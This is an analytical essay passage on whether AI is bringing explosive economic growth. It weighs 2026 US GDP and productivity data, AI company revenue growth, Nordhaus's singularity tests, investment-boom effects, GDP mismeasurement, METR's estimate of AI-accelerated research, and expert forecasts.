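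US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 per cent in the second (Bureau of Economic Analysis, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026*, 2026). Brown (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026) attributes the upward revision from 3.4 per cent to AI construction, software and consumer spending. One good quarter is weak evidence of a new era. The rate was 0.1 per cent in the first quarter of 2025, 4 per cent in the second and 0.2 per cent in the fourth, and the fund expects 2.3 per cent for 2026 as a whole.

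Statisticians subtract an imported AI chip from American GDP only because they have already counted it as investment, so its net effect is zero. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* (2026) is therefore wrong to conclude that AI investment is holding growth back, a claim it bases on an estimate that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 percentage points off American growth in the third quarter. Some of the output that American AI spending generates is in Taiwan and South Korea, which is one more reason to look at the world total.

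### How fast the AI sector is growing

Hanson's early sign of a new era is a small sector already growing at the new era's rate, though he warned that most such sectors slow down as they get larger. His candidate in 2000 was computer hardware, which has not produced a new era. Computers have since spread widely, but Jones points out that falling prices have outweighed this spread, and by his and Tonetti's figures computing's share of American income is lower now than in the late 1990s.

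Unlike with hardware, spending on AI is growing too. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd (2026) added up the revenue of the leading AI companies, leaving out Google's Gemini. Figures for two companies have come out since. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) covers Anthropic's securities filing of 2 November, and Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct* (2026) covers the results of Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips. The table turns each growth rate into a doubling time.

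| Revenue | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies | 2024 | 3.2-fold | 7 months |
| Leading AI companies | 2025 | 4.7-fold | 5 months |
| Leading AI companies | early 2026 | 8-fold | 4 months |
| Anthropic | year to the third quarter of 2026 | 12-fold | 3 months |
| Anthropic | third quarter of 2026 alone | 4.7-fold | 5 months |
| Nvidia | year to its latest quarter | 2-fold | 12 months |

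The acceleration in the first three rows comes partly from Anthropic's rising share of the total, since it had been growing tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold. Todd thought the crucial question was whether Anthropic could keep up its pace once it made up most of the total. So far its growth has slowed. According to the filing, its revenue rose 144 per cent in the second quarter and 47 per cent in the third, when it reached 17 billion dollars. Hanson warned about this kind of slowing, although 47 per cent a quarter still matches the whole industry's pace in 2025.

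The sector is also a very small part of the world economy. World product is about 120 trillion dollars a year at market exchange rates. At the rate of its latest quarter, Anthropic's revenue is 68 billion dollars a year, or 0.06 per cent of that. Nvidia's quarterly revenue was 115.8 billion dollars, about 93 per cent of it from data centres. That data-centre revenue comes to about 430 billion a year, or 0.36 per cent of world product. The two figures overlap, because some of Anthropic's revenue ends up paying for chips. If chips are roughly half the cost of a data centre, which is only a guess, the world is spending about 0.7 per cent of its output on building AI capacity.

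If a sector with 0.36 per cent of output kept doubling every year while everything else grew 3 per cent, it would make up half the world economy in about eight and a half years. Total growth would still stay below 5 per cent until about 2030, so today's ordinary growth figures neither rule out this path nor support it. AI only partly meets Hanson's early sign of a new era, because its revenue has grown at these rates for about three years, whereas science, his example of an early sign of industry, kept its 15-year doubling time for well over a century.

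### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the Yale economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of a new era in national statistics. He starts from a model with two inputs, labour and "information capital", meaning computers and software. If the elasticity of substitution between them is above 1, then as computers improve, their share of income rises and growth keeps speeding up. In his example, where the elasticity is 1.25, computers improve by 10 per cent a year and the number of workers stays the same, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. Wages also rise faster and faster, though workers' share of income shrinks almost to nothing.

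Nordhaus drew six tests from this model and applied them to American data up to about 2014. The last one addresses the view that statistics miss most of the gains from computing. If that view is right, the industries that use computers should at least show faster productivity growth.

| Expected before a take-off | What Nordhaus found | Evidence now | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity between capital and labour above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Most studies find 0.3 to 0.7 | Not met |
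| Faster productivity growth | No, slower since 1970 | 2.2% a year since 2019, up from 1.5% | Partly met |
| Rising capital share of income | Yes, slowly | Labour's share is the lowest since 1947 | Met |
| Capital growing ever faster than output | No | A boom in investment, but only a recent one | Not met |
| Computers and software a rising share of capital | Yes, slowly | Investment in both is growing quickly | Partly met |
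| Faster productivity growth outside the computer industry | No | Manufacturing up 0.4% in a year | Not met |

Hanson wrote in *Failed Singularity Model*, on Overcoming Bias, that the data contradicted four of the six predictions, but Nordhaus classed one of these, the elasticity, as ambiguous. Past data are also least able to settle that test, because machines able to do whole jobs would replace workers more easily than the machines studied so far.

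Nordhaus set the threshold for a singularity at growth of 20 per cent a year. In his simulation, growth reaches that rate when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. Capital's share had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, and on that trend it would reach 80 per cent around 2100.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts workers' share of output in American business, outside farming, at 53.0 per cent, which leaves a non-labour share of 47 per cent. At Nordhaus's pace, that share would take another 70 years to rise the remaining 33 points to 80 per cent, so his date has hardly changed. The fall in workers' share is consistent with a coming era of machine workers, but it began long before modern AI, and Nordhaus admitted that economists do not understand its causes. The size of the share also depends on how it is defined, and Jones's simulations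 start with a capital share of 38.2 per cent.

### Is AI raising productivity?

American output per hour rose by 2.0 per cent in 2023, 3.2 per cent in 2024 and 2.3 per cent in 2025. In the third quarter of 2026 it grew at an annual rate of 3.6 per cent, but it was only 2.1 per cent higher than a year earlier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics based the 3.6 per cent figure on the first estimate of output, so the revised figure, due on 8 December, will probably be higher.

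When productivity grew at a rate of 4.9 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, ColoradoBiz reported that many economists credited AI investment, which was raising output while companies hired less. Productivity growth was much weaker the following year, and an explanation of the third-quarter growth should account for that too. The best recent year for productivity growth was 2024, when businesses used AI far less than they do now.

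On average, output per hour has grown 0.7 percentage points a year faster since late 2019 than in the previous twelve years. Aghion and Bunel expected AI to add that much each year, but the faster growth began three years before ChatGPT. This only brings growth back to 2.2 per cent, its average since 1947. Productivity in manufacturing, where robots would matter most, is almost flat. Output per hour also rises whenever workers get more equipment, so a boom in data centres raises it even if the software has not yet made anybody more productive. According to Mint, the IMF warned that companies are spending heavily on chips, data centres and power before productivity has improved widely.

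### Why a boom can look like a new era

Investment counts as output in the year it takes place, whether or not it pays off. Railways in the 1840s and fibre-optic cables in the 1990s both raised growth while companies were building them, and both left useful networks behind, though investors lost a great deal of money. Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports that American investment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 per cent in information equipment and 9.6 per cent in software.

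Some of this may replace other investment. Home building shrank by 3.3 per cent in the same quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, writes that data centres squeezed it out, while Boston 25 News blames high mortgage rates. Both explanations can be right if borrowing for data centres helps keep interest rates high.

In a new era of the kind the growth models describe, the AI sector's own output would pay for its expansion. It is not yet clear that this is happening. Anthropic had an operating loss of 567 million dollars in the third quarter, after an operating profit in the second, and it has committed to spending about 895 billion dollars in the coming years. That equals 13 years of sales at its present revenue, but the company would take in that much within about two years if revenue kept growing 4.7-fold a year. Whether the commitments are prudent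 or ruinous depends almost entirely on how long the growth lasts. Nvidia is very profitable, with net income of 65.3 billion dollars in the quarter, but its customers are the companies investing in AI, and its sales would fall if they lost confidence.

In an IMF scenario where AI disappoints, American share prices fall by 20 per cent, and by 2028 global growth is down 1.1 per cent relative to the IMF's main forecast. Such a crash would not rule out machines starting a new era later, just as the railway crash did not end the industrial era.

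### What GDP leaves out

Gross domestic product (GDP), the measure behind all these growth rates, weights each product by what people spend on it. If people double their use of something that makes up 1 per cent of spending, growth rises by about one point. A free chatbot has a weight of zero, however useful it is. If someone drafts a contract with AI instead of paying a lawyer 500 dollars, GDP falls by 500 dollars although she still has her contract. When a model improves at the same subscription price, the gain doesn't appear in the statistics unless somebody adjusts the price for quality. Competition from open models also pushes prices well below what AI is worth to its users, as Todd notes. Conversable Economist (2026) adds that research that gave people several more decades of healthy life might matter more to them than any effect on output.

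Nordhaus partly answered this. Such errors matter only for what consumers buy, because if a bank uses AI whose quality statisticians underrate, the gain should still appear in the bank's output. He looked for these gains outside the computer industry and found none.

Mismeasurement could conceal a good deal of AI's present benefit, but not explosive growth. If growth were 30 per cent and the measured rate were 3 per cent, the statistics would be missing some 32 trillion dollars of new output in a single year. De Long's generous correction for new goods adds only about 0.7 percentage points to growth.

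### Faster progress inside the AI companies

The clearest acceleration so far is in AI itself. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to Anthropic's internal data for an assessment published in November 2026. METR estimated that the company's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably comes from AI helping with the research. Readers cannot fully check these estimates because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors.

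This is direct evidence that the research loop has started. It does not show that the loop will keep accelerating, because a loop that later levels off also speeds up at first. A second and third doubling of the pace would be much stronger evidence of continued acceleration.

The consequences for world product are even more distant. Much paid work lacks the clear goal and checkable result of a well-specified task, and weak links, the tasks where progress is slow, limit what faster progress on other tasks can add to output. Anthropic's figures illustrate the gap between capability and economic effect. METR found the company's models improving faster in the autumn, just after its revenue growth had dropped by two-thirds.

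### What forecasters expect

Economists and AI researchers seem to disagree widely about the next few years, often because they are answering different questions. The IMF forecasts output, which it expects to grow by 3.4 per cent worldwide in 2027. Oxford Economics, cited by Kommersant, predicted early in 2026 that AI investment would add 0.4 percentage points to American growth. Moll and Imas, with their baseline of 4 to 5 per cent, are at the optimistic end among economists.

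Surveys of people who work on AI tend to ask what AI will be able to do. Anthropic's *The AI expectations gap* (2026) found that 91 per cent of the staff who responded expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. Someone who holds that view could still expect economic growth of 3 per cent in 2030, since a discovery can take decades to change what an economy produces.

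Forecasts for a broader milestone are later. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts of when AI will outperform even very good professionals (90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting contests. Both dates assume that it happens this century, so they leave out the chance that it takes longer.
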